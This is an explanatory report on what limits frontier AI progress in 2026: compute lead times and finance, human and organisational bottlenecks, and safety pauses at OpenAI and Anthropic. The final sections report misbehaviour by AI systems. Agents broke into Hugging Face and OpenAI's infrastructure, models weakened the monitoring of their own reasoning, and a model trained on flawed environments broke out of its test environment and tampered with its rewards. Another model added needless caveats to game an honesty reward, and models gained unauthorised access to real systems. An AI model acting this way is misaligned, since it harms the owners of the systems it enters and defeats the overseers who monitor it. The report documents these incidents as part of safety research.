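A data centre for hundreds of thousands of chips usually takes one to two years to build, according to an analysis of lead times by Epoch AI. But xAI built its first Colossus data centre, with over 100,000 chips, in 122 days, while Meta expects to finish Hyperion, a site of more than 1.5 gigawatts, in late 2029 or 2030, four to five years after the project began. Developers build the largest sites in stages, so a lab can often start using the first buildings while work continues on the others. Installing the chips once they arrive is quicker. The cloud company CoreWeave needed about three months in May 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year.

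The largest data centres may also need new power plants. Large American plants have taken two to six years to build, and Epoch AI expects two to three for those serving AI, because wealthy customers can remove some obstacles. Permits can add to the wait. Federal environmental reviews took about four and a half years on average between 2010 and 2018, though Epoch AI expects them to matter less in the current political climate. Local opposition can also delay or stop a project.

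Labs and their suppliers must arrange finance before most of this work can begin. Worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, equal to about 3 percent of US GDP. This spending used up most of the operating profits of the large cloud companies leading the construction. Their spending has been growing by about 70 percent a year, which they can't sustain from profits alone unless profits grow at a similar rate.

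Investors were still willing to invest very large sums. OpenAI raised $122 billion in early 2026, which its finance chief, Sarah Friar, called the biggest private fundraising ever. But some investors were already questioning the company's strategy, The Irish Times reported in *OpenAI investors question $852bn valuation as strategy shifts* (2026). Zhang reported in *台积电Q3净利润7631亿元新台币超预期，同比激增68.7%，毛利率小幅承压* that CoreWeave's shares and bonds fell sharply in October amid wider doubts about the returns on AI spending. Park attributed a fall in Asian chip shares that week partly to calls for slower AI development, so such calls can affect a lab's finances before they change its work.

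### Why larger clusters take longer

Epoch AI argues that compute will become harder to expand as the amounts grow. In the past, a lab could rent the chips it needed within days. To expand further, it had to buy chips, and then wait for new data centres. Eventually it will need new chip factories.

| Main obstacle | Compute investment | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About 0 years |
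| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 years |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. Investors don't know how much AI will earn, so they are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion at once. They will probably fund a smaller one, see what the resulting models earn, and then decide about the next. With longer lead times, they have to wait longer before each decision.

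OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute in mid-2025, and the value was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would reach $1 trillion around 2030. Epoch AI's best guess is that longer lead times would push this back to about 2035. A single project's lead time would grow by less than two years as the value rose from $15 billion to $1 trillion, but the delays accumulate over successive rounds of investment. Epoch AI also says each tenfold increase in value might add as little as four months to lead times, which would make the slowdown much milder.

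So far, OpenAI's spending has sped up. Its cloud bill rose from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025, and it has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. One reason the slowdown has not arrived may be that OpenAI and Anthropic can still take a larger share of the compute that others are building. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025.

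This can't continue for long. If two labs with 20 percent of the world's compute quadruple their own each year while the total triples, they will have about 40 percent after two and a half years and more than 80 percent after five. Their compute could then grow only as fast as the industry could produce chips. Epoch AI estimates that continuing to quadruple compute each year would require spending to more than double annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It thinks this would be feasible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth. Progress would continue even if compute grew more slowly, because steady spending would still add chips each year and researchers would still find better methods.

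### Whether the labs chose the shortage

Lead times explain why a lab can't get many more chips this month, but not why it didn't order them two years ago. Albergotti (2026) reported in *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* that several frontier labs were worried in spring 2026 that they had bought too little compute. They had failed either to foresee how quickly demand would grow or to secure the energy, chips or data-centre leases they now needed. Albergotti added that shortages would have held back even a company willing to spend irresponsibly.

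Amodei had already explained why Anthropic didn't buy more compute. Patel asked him why a company expecting AI as capable as "a country of geniuses" within a few years wouldn't want the largest data centre it could get. Amodei said he was fairly confident about the technology but much less sure how soon it would bring in trillions of dollars. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and was running at about $10 billion a year at the start of 2026. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $100 billion a year by the end of 2026 and $1,000 billion by the end of 2027. But if Anthropic committed to buying $1,000 billion of compute a year from then on, Amodei said, it would go bankrupt even with revenue of $800 billion.

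Suppose a lab with $10 billion in revenue makes this commitment and then grows only fivefold a year. After two years it has $250 billion in revenue and owes $1 trillion a year for compute. The $750 billion gap is about six times OpenAI's record fundraising, and the lab would have to fill it again the next year unless revenue caught up. If the contracts last five years, as in Amodei's example, the total commitment is $5 trillion.

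The next table compares this plan with a cautious one that commits the lab to $250 billion of compute a year. It uses Amodei's simplified assumption that each dollar of compute used to serve customers brings in three dollars of revenue. In both plans, the lab serves as much demand as it can before giving chips to research. The table leaves out salaries and other costs, and all figures are in billions of dollars for one year.

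| Compute bought | Customers' demand | Revenue | Compute left for research | Surplus or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 250 | 250 | 167 | 0 |
| 250 | 1,000 | 750 | 0 | +500 |
| 1,000 | 250 | 250 | 917 | −750 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 667 | 0 |

If a lab buys compute cautiously and demand is unexpectedly high, it makes a large profit but has no chips left for research, so in practice it would turn some customers away. If it buys boldly and demand is low, it has more compute for research than in any other case, but it eventually runs out of money. A lab can survive buying too little but perhaps not buying too much, so it has good reason to buy less than it would want if growth went well.

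Patel objected that a lab with so many artificial geniuses could put them to work on AI research, even if other industries were slow to pay for them. Amodei thought spending $1 trillion a year would bring some gain over $300 billion, but not enough to justify the risk of bankruptcy. Patel answered that the gain would be substantial if a competitor was spending $1 trillion.

Amodei also said the industry couldn't produce enough compute to meet a $10 trillion commitment from mid-2027. He expected it to add 10 to 15 gigawatts in 2026 and to triple the amount added each year, reaching about 300 gigawatts in 2029. At his price of $10 billion to $15 billion a year per gigawatt, the capacity added in 2029 alone would cost $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year. This supports his point that the industry as a whole is betting on very rapid growth, even if no single lab takes on all the risk.

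OpenAI criticised Anthropic's caution in an April memo. It described Anthropic as "operating on a meaningfully smaller curve", with 3 to 4 gigawatts expected by the end of 2026 and 7 to 8 a year later. OpenAI was planning for 30 gigawatts by 2030. It argued that too little compute would eventually limit Anthropic's products and its ability to serve customers. Some observers suspected that Anthropic had limited the release of Claude Mythos because it was short of chips. Amodei had earlier accused unnamed rivals of "YOLO-ing", or spending recklessly.

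Both companies had reasons to be biased. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026) reported that OpenAI sent the memo soon after Anthropic announced Mythos, when Anthropic was considering a share offering. OpenAI also had to defend its spending. Later that month, Altman and Friar issued a joint statement dismissing reports of internal friction over compute as "ridiculous", according to PitchBook's *OpenAI* (2026).

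Later revenue figures gave some support to both sides. Anthropic's annual revenue rate passed $30 billion by early April, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year, well ahead of the tenfold path that Amodei had considered too risky to plan for. But revenue grew 45 percent that quarter, which would be only 4.4-fold growth if sustained for a year, slightly below the fivefold growth in the example. A lab that had made commitments in the spring assuming tenfold growth would continue would have had reason to worry by the autumn.

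Anthropic also corrected part of its mistake within months. In April it signed large new agreements with Amazon and Google, and it later agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, more than twice its entire cloud bill for 2025. By May, outside forecasts put Anthropic's capacity at 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, well above OpenAI's estimate. At least some of its shortage had therefore come from its own earlier caution, and it could relieve that part by paying more.

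The xAI deal is also evidence that not every lab is short of compute. Colossus 1 has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, roughly half of what xAI was using at the end of 2025. xAI was expanding Colossus 2 at the same time, but it still rented out the Colossus 1 chips instead of using them for its own research. Either it needed the money or it couldn't make equally good use of the chips itself. The deal didn't increase the American labs' total supply of compute.

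### What a larger effort could buy

Some economic models suggest the world should be spending far more on AI. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) describes a model in which investment pays for compute, compute allows AI to automate more tasks, and some of the extra output pays for further investment. A single imaginary planner decides how much to invest to make a typical household as well off as possible over its lifetime. The planner immediately puts about 20 percent of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, into AI.

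A later paper, *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), puts the best level of AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, about 24 percent of world output. The figure is so high mainly because the world pays workers about $50 trillion a year and, in the model, AI can eventually do all of their work, so reaching that point sooner is worth an enormous amount. In another version of the model, AI companies capture only part of the value of their research, and there is a 50 percent chance that AI can never automate more than 30 percent of tasks. The best level of investment then falls to about 15 percent of world output, still at least 15 times the actual level in 2026.

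These results are weak evidence of how fast a lab could go. The planner counts benefits to everyone, while a lab's investors count only what the lab can earn, and the planner can't go bankrupt. The model includes extra costs for expanding quickly, but it doesn't explicitly represent the years needed to build factories and power plants. It also assumes AI can replace manual workers without robots. Epoch AI advises against treating the model's outputs as precise predictions, and Potlogea and Ho were unsure why they differed so much from actual investment. But if the assumptions are even roughly right, society would gain from much more investment than private investors will fund, before counting any harm from AI.

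In July 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a US national project could carry out a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP (arithmetic operations) by the end of 2027. The run would use about 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4's. The estimate assumes that the project would have ample political support and that the government would combine the private sector's compute.

Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. The first starts from NASA's budget at the peak of the Apollo programme, which was 0.8 percent of US GDP. The same share today would be about $244 billion a year. The calculation assumes that the project spends this much for three years, that 80 percent goes on hardware, and that chips deliver 30 percent more computation per dollar each year. If the chips then ran for 100 days at 40 percent of their maximum speed, using a faster, lower-precision number format, they would perform 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations.

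The second method extends the trend in Nvidia's sales and gives 27 million H100-equivalents in the United States. Epoch AI calculates that a 100-day run on these chips would total about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, but at the same 40 percent of maximum speed, the total should be about 1.8 × 10²⁹. With this correction, the two methods' results are closer, and the headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹ is slightly high but reasonable.

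Running all 27 million chips in one place would take 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average consumption. Epoch AI thinks the government could supply that much power, because energy companies were already planning 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity for 2027 and the government could give the project priority. In that case, chips would be a tighter limit than electricity.

The estimate is now partly out of date, because the AI industry's spending in 2026 is about four times the $244 billion a year that Epoch AI imagined. A government that matched the Apollo programme would therefore no longer add an unusual amount of money. It would mainly help by pooling compute that companies now use separately. Pooling all the compute the five labs had at the end of 2025 would have produced a project with about 3.5 times as much as OpenAI. Under the square-root rule in Gan's model, that project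 would have done research about 1.9 times as fast as OpenAI, if staff were no obstacle and it used the same share of its chips for research. Epoch AI warns that a much larger training run also requires a series of smaller trial runs to find problems, and these take time even when chips and money are plentiful.

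## The case that people and organisations set the limit

Chips run experiments, but people still choose the experiments, fix them when they break and judge whether the results are real. If those people are already busy, extra chips will mostly produce results that nobody has time to use. A lab with money, hardware and strong reasons to hurry could therefore still be unable to move faster.

### Where work piles up

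Epoch AI has divided AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing experiments, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing them and communicating the findings. AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools, have greatly sped up coding. This creates more work for the people responsible for everything else.

Every, a technology publication, reported in July 2026 that OpenAI's engineers could ship code 10 or even 100 times as fast as before AI. Product managers and sales staff were submitting code too. But the engineers who maintained internal systems felt they were doing little more than keeping up. Emma Tang, head of one of the infrastructure teams, said they often used the word "deluge".

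People also have to check what AI systems produce. On October 6, OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). This suggests that AI research could need similar checking. It may well take more work, because a computer can verify a formal proof, while a lab has to test a proposed training method at scale.

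Choosing what to test matters most when each test takes a lot of compute. Suppose a lab has enough chips to run two large tests a month, and one idea in ten works. It will find a good idea about every five months. If better judgement raises the success rate to one in five, it will find one about every two and a half months, the same improvement as doubling its chips. Agents that only add to the list of untested ideas don't speed this up.

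Hiring eases this limit slowly because new staff need help from experienced colleagues. Teams working in parallel also often duplicate one another's work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2026 economic model, represents this duplication with an exponent, λ, on total research effort. If λ were 0.5, doubling the effort would make progress only 1.41 times as fast.

### What OpenAI measured

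In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this means 24.8 hours of agent running time for every eight-hour human workday. The total includes agents started by other agents, and many run at the same time. Until June, agents had run for fewer hours than people worked. By October, the average had reached 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day.

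Spending grew even faster. The median researcher used over $600 worth of agents a day in mid-August and $2,400 worth a day in October, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* (Emberson) documents this growth. But these figures measure how much researchers use agents, and an agent can run all day on an approach that fails. Spending also grew partly because researchers switched to more expensive models.

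OpenAI's count of experiments is closer to a measure of research. In August, the number per active experimenter was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025. This could mean that researchers had been short of time until agents helped them. But OpenAI also had much more compute than in 2025, and it did not separate the effect of agents from the effect of compute.

OpenAI classified the text that agents produced under Epoch AI's six phases to see what work they were doing. Every kind of work had grown since January, but high-level planning was still a minimal share. This measure probably understates the agents' part in planning, because a decision may take one sentence while the code to carry it out takes thousands of lines. OpenAI also said that people still set its research priorities and decided which results to pursue.

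The company used another AI system to judge whether agents had succeeded at their tasks, and left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An intervention could be a one-line correction or an hour of repairs, so the figure doesn't measure how much human time these tasks still needed. Leaving out uncertain cases may also make the agents look more successful than they were, since research that calls for judgement often has no clear outcome.

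In a November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI estimated that agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in October, up from 23 percent in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent. Success also depended heavily on the type of work. From August 1 to October 18, agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 percent at writing code that serves models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

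OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. This could have a large effect on the success rate. At the rates above, a team's agents would succeed 52 percent of the time if given equal numbers of monitoring and serving tasks. If the team learned to give them four monitoring tasks for every serving task, they would succeed 68 percent of the time without any improvement in the model. The team would still benefit, but its people would have to do the harder work themselves.

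Agents have also removed some organisational delays. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help researchers with broken experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts to one of the main technical support channels also fell, and OpenAI knew of no other human-run channel where the questions had gone. Most of the company's other figures measure activity, but the drop in posts suggests that researchers were spending less time waiting for colleagues.

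Agents may soon provide ideas as well. In interviews for the November report, OpenAI's researchers said the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra came from people, and complained about agents' research judgement. But they said Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about pretraining for the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. IFP, a Washington think tank, describes an open-ended AI safety research project in which Anthropic's models achieved a 97 percent improvement, compared with 23 percent for two human researchers given a similar amount of time.

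### Why faster coding may not mean faster research

Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, describes how much a whole job speeds up when only part of it does. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. Suppose a project takes 20 days, of which ten go on coding and ten on everything else. If agents make the coding ten times faster, it takes one day and the project takes 11, so the whole goes about 1.8 times faster. The other work now fills ten of the 11 days. Making the coding another ten times faster would save less than a day, while cutting the other work by a fifth would save two.

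| Share of work that agents speed up | Ten times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20.0 |

The first row uses a figure from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which estimated that Claude, the company's model, led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. "Leading" means doing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The estimate weights tasks by the time people would need for them and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. If Claude did that 26 percent instantly and helped with nothing else, the work overall would go only 1.4 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with tasks it doesn't lead, or smaller, because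 supervision takes time.

This arithmetic supports the organisational explanation only if human work fills the other ten days of the project. If those days are spent waiting for chips, it supports the compute explanation.

Amdahl's law also assumes a fixed mix of work, but researchers can change what they do when code takes less effort to write. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that in the second quarter of 2026 the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic said this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In July, Thomas Kwa of METR, a research group that tests AI models, used the figure to question whether work other than coding is a strict bottleneck.

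Kwa's *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* uses the example of an engineer who used to spend half the day coding. If every project needs a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work, even instant coding would let the engineer finish only twice as many projects, and so write only twice as much code. Anthropic's engineers wrote eight times as much. Kwa concluded that under standard economic assumptions, agents had more than doubled each researcher's productivity. Others at METR disagree. One reply was that faster coding may let a team test more ideas without finding good ones more often, in which case much of the extra code adds little.

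METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's progress on well-defined tasks was about twice its earlier pace. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is strong evidence against a fixed human limit at Anthropic, because under such a limit progress should barely have sped up, even with many agents at work. Research without clear answers may depend more on people, though. The evidence is weaker across the industry, since IFP notes that as of August, Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up in AI capabilities.

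### Can researchers replace chips?

A lab short of chips might use its researchers to design better experiments, and a lab short of researchers might run more experiments and choose among them less carefully. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 percent. If researchers become twice as expensive relative to compute and σ is 2, a lab that wants to keep its costs down will use four times as much compute per researcher. If σ is 0, it will keep the same ratio.

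When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and a lab can make up for a shortage of one with more of the other. When it is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input holds back the whole lab. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine research compute K and labour L into a single quantity of research effort:

F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

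Here γ is the weight on compute. The table shows what happens if a lab gets ten times the labour with the same chips, assuming the two inputs start equal and have equal weight. Ten times the chips with the same labour gives the same results.

| σ | Research effort with ten times the labour | Most that any amount of labour could achieve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 times | 1 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times |
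| 1 | 3.2 times | No limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | No limit |

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Their first method measured how compute per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of compute. It gave σ = 2.58, which would make chips and researchers easy to substitute for each other.

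Their second method assumed that researchers need experiments close to the size of the newest models. These experiments take more compute as models grow, so a lab can have many more chips without being able to run more experiments. This method gave σ = −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

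The results conflict because the price of a calculation fell sharply while the cost of a frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Labs used more and more compute per employee. If research depends on calculations, labs were switching to the cheaper input, but if it depends on large experiments, they kept paying for these even as they became more expensive, which suggests they had no good alternative.

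Neither result is reliable enough to settle the dispute. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed that every lab used a third as much for research as for training, in every year. The exact fraction would not affect their results if it had stayed constant. But the second method depends on how many frontier experiments a lab could run, and assuming a constant fraction fixes that number in advance. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the second estimate could therefore be badly wrong. Their headcounts also include staff outside research.

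Newer papers extend the theory but don't resolve the conflict. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) allows for shortages of human labour and of compute for experiments, inference and training, any of which could weaken the feedback from better AI to faster research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* assumes that research tasks are complements, so the tasks only people can do hold back the rest. It leaves out shortages of compute for experiments.

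The dispute is partly about timing. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, argues that a shortage of compute may not slow AI-driven research until late in the process, while Epoch AI counters that research would stall at a "compute wall" if the inputs are complements, Tom's Hardware reported. In Whitfill and Wu's model, when σ is below 1, AI that fully replaces researchers produces explosive progress with fixed chips only if each discovery makes the next proportional improvement easier to find. In that case, human researchers could have produced an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

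OpenAI's November report adds a small piece of newer evidence. In a survey of 101 people, the median researcher would have given up 30 percent of their team's compute, or 40 percent of its headcount, to keep frontier agents for three months. If the two losses would hurt equally and σ is 1, compute counts about 1.4 times as much as headcount in a team's output. But the question was hypothetical. Researchers may also have accepted the larger cut to headcount because agents can do some of the work of missing colleagues but can't replace missing chips, and because a shrinking team could keep its best people.

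Labs can now use chips to do some of researchers' work, by running AI agents. OpenAI awarded $1.5 million in stock per employee in 2025, or about $6,000 per working day, while its median researcher used $2,400 of agents a day in October. A lab that is short of engineers can therefore buy a lot of extra help for less than another employee would cost. But running more agents takes more chips, so part of its shortage of people becomes a shortage of compute. Where agents still do poorly, such as in writing the code that serves models, the lab has to find more people or wait.

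### Reorganisations, departures and the division of chips

Differences between labs suggest that the quality of a lab's models depends on more than chips. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's compute was not far below Anthropic's at the end of 2025, yet Meta's models trailed Anthropic's.

Meta spent much of 2025 reorganising. In April, it released two Llama 4 models and announced a larger one, Behemoth, which was still in training and was not released that year. In June, Meta moved its AI teams into a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and in October it cut about 600 jobs there. The division released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, a year after Llama 4.

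That year is the clearest candidate for a delay with organisational causes, but the reorganisation can't explain all of it. Llama 4 had disappointed many developers before Meta created the new division, so the reorganisation was partly a response to slow progress. Nobody can say whether it added months or saved them without knowing when the old teams would have finished a comparable model.

xAI lost many of its senior people. By February 2026, half of its 12 founders had left, and it merged with SpaceX that month. The departures may help explain why xAI later rented out Colossus 1 instead of using it for research, though it kept building data centres after its founders began to leave.

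In April 2023, Google merged its two AI labs, Google Brain and DeepMind, which had been developing large models separately. By late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken OpenAI's GPT-5. The merger may have helped by ending duplicate work and competition for chips between the labs, though Google also had more chips of its own than any rival.

OpenAI's leaders have had to decide which teams get the company's chips. In May 2024, Jan Leike, who had co-led its team on controlling superhuman AI, resigned and said the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. The shortage slowed that team's safety research, but other teams had the chips, so it doesn't show that OpenAI's overall research slowed. The company can also reassign chips quickly, as it did when it restricted work on Astra in August 2026.

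People are harder to reassign because their skills are more specialised. OpenAI's count of workweeks devoted to safety and alignment rose 77 percent between January and September 2026, the largest absolute increase of any research area it tracked. EconoTimes reported that OpenAI attributed the increase to new hires, staff moving from other work and the aftermath of the July security incident. The count does not measure how long other projects waited for the people who moved.

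The most direct test of whether people or chips hold up research would be to measure how long finished experiments wait for someone to look at them. Anthropic has proposed that labs publish how much research AI performs, how well they oversee their agents and how they allocate compute, but these measures would not include that waiting time.

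## The case that labs are holding back for safety

In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each postponed planned training. Leaders of both companies gave much the same reason: AI was becoming more capable faster than they were learning to control it. If that was their real motive, at least two of the five frontier labs could have gone faster and chose not to.

### The argument for slowing down

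OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, believes the company doesn't fully understand the systems it trains. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), he described large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise researchers and become harder to interpret as models improve. He also had "a strong expectation", based on internal results, that the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement.

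Much of Pachocki's concern is about generalisation, or whether a model that behaves well in training will also behave well in unfamiliar situations. During RL, labs often have another AI system judge a model's actions against written principles, and reward the model for following them. He thinks this works well on average but depends on which situations the training covers. The OpenAI agents that hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July followed a rule against manipulating people, but acted against the values OpenAI had taught them in other ways. Labs also try to build on examples of good behaviour in pretraining text, but a model that is then trained hard enough on difficult goals can learn to bend its principles to reach them.

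Because neither method is fully reliable, OpenAI also monitors how its models reason. The models work through problems in writing before they act, and the company tries not to reward or punish what they write, so that they have no direct incentive to hide a bad plan. Pachocki reported that this monitoring was becoming less dependable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which OpenAI does have to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without written reasoning. He expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress. A lab without that confidence could have spare chips that it couldn't use responsibly.

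Pachocki thinks the best argument for continuing quickly is that AI systems are becoming able to break into all but the most secure computers, and defenders will need strong, well-aligned models to protect them. He thought this did not excuse recklessness, but he wrote that OpenAI would keep directing its research towards recursive self-improvement because he saw no other way to stay at the frontier. He proposed making alignment and monitoring part of that research, holding back further scaling when necessary, and coordinating a slowdown with others.

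In his September essay, Dario Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a group of agents worked together on attacks that nobody had requested. Amodei worried that within six to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned group could take over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

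He did not support a slowdown in 2023, when some researchers first called for one. Models then were too weak to reveal much about how to control stronger ones, so he saw little that labs could do with the extra time. By 2026 he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, doubts that this would be enough. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and probably an agreement with China.

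One of Anthropic's experiments shows one way labs could use the time. In RL, models practise in environments, which combine a task with software that scores the result. Some environments contain flaws that let a model score well by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes deliberately training a model on 80 real environments with such flaws. In later simulations, the model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, and would tamper with its own rewards. The same model before this training, and several that Anthropic had released, misbehaved less.

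Finding and repairing such environments should therefore make models safer, and it takes people time. But the experiment doesn't measure how much harm a few flawed environments would do among many good ones, and Anthropic says that cheating in training is not the only cause of misalignment.

Amodei's second essay, published in November, explains why he would slow down but not stop. He thinks that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits will be great, and that companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He also argues that a leading company can improve its rivals' behaviour by example, which he calls a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies often take more interest in the practice.

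Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence and encouraging its rivals to do the same. If Anthropic's safety standards are still far too low, as Mowshowitz believes, persuading rivals to match them does little to make up for a faster race.

### What OpenAI paused

On July 20, OpenAI found that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the container service that gave models a separate place to run code during training, and later restored it with restrictions, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. The agents had also broken into Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI did not name the four, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI hasn't said how long the full shutdown lasted, only that it restored a limited way of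 running code "fairly quickly" and then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume.

OpenAI also stopped RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It spent the time strengthening its research environments, attacking them to find weaknesses, and extending its monitoring. The company did not report any pause in pretraining.

OpenAI's hold on its largest planned RL run was still in force on August 18, and the company gave no end date. OpenAI said it wanted more evidence of good behaviour from smaller runs before going ahead, and those runs continued during the hold. Sam Altman said around that date that OpenAI's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

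OpenAI began limiting work with Astra on August 7, when it decided that it could not rule out a Critical level of ability in cyberattacks. Axios reported that Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attacks. OpenAI required its strictest security for all work with Astra and monitored the model whenever it used tools. Some training and tests already met the new standard, but many others stopped until staff could move them to more secure systems, starting with safety and alignment work. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after the limits began, though the last of the paused research may have resumed earlier or later.

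At a staff meeting later that month, Altman discussed a voluntary pause with rival labs, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). OpenAI paused training again at the end of September. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) that the company had stopped training its latest models as more reports emerged of agents gaining access to sensitive areas and behaving unexpectedly. The report doesn't say how long the pause lasted or whether it covered all training or only RL, so the pause is weak evidence of how much OpenAI was willing to give up.

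OpenAI has since said that its pauses in training and evaluation hurt its competitive position, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). This is plausible, but OpenAI's description doesn't quantify the harm.

### What Anthropic paused

Anthropic had interrupted its own work several times before the summer, though it disclosed the details only at the end of August. In February, it undid three days of reinforcement learning on a preview version of Claude Mythos because the model had begun writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and was adding needless caveats to win a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic changed the training environments before continuing.

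By spring, Anthropic was creating RL environments faster than it could check them. It had also accidentally trained some models on their written reasoning, which can teach a model to hide what it is thinking. In April, the company froze all changes to its main set of environments for about a month and rebuilt the software behind them. It found problems in more than 10 percent of the environments and removed those until staff had fixed them. Some of the problems encouraged cheating, and others were broken tasks. Fixing broken tasks also makes training more effective, so the freeze may have made up for part of the delay it caused.

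That month, Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers temporarily left pretraining and RL to work on security and safeguards, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet criteria before returning to its normal work, and most had done so by early summer. The company said that Mythos was now capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and that its older security methods were no longer adequate for the way it used AI agents.

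In late July, Anthropic reported that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during tests. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported another case in early August. Anthropic paused its partners' cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own. It also stopped using higher-risk reinforcement learning (RL) environments for several weeks while it built a system to detect and block escape attempts. By August 31 most RL had resumed, though some environments still needed manual checks or better monitoring (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026).

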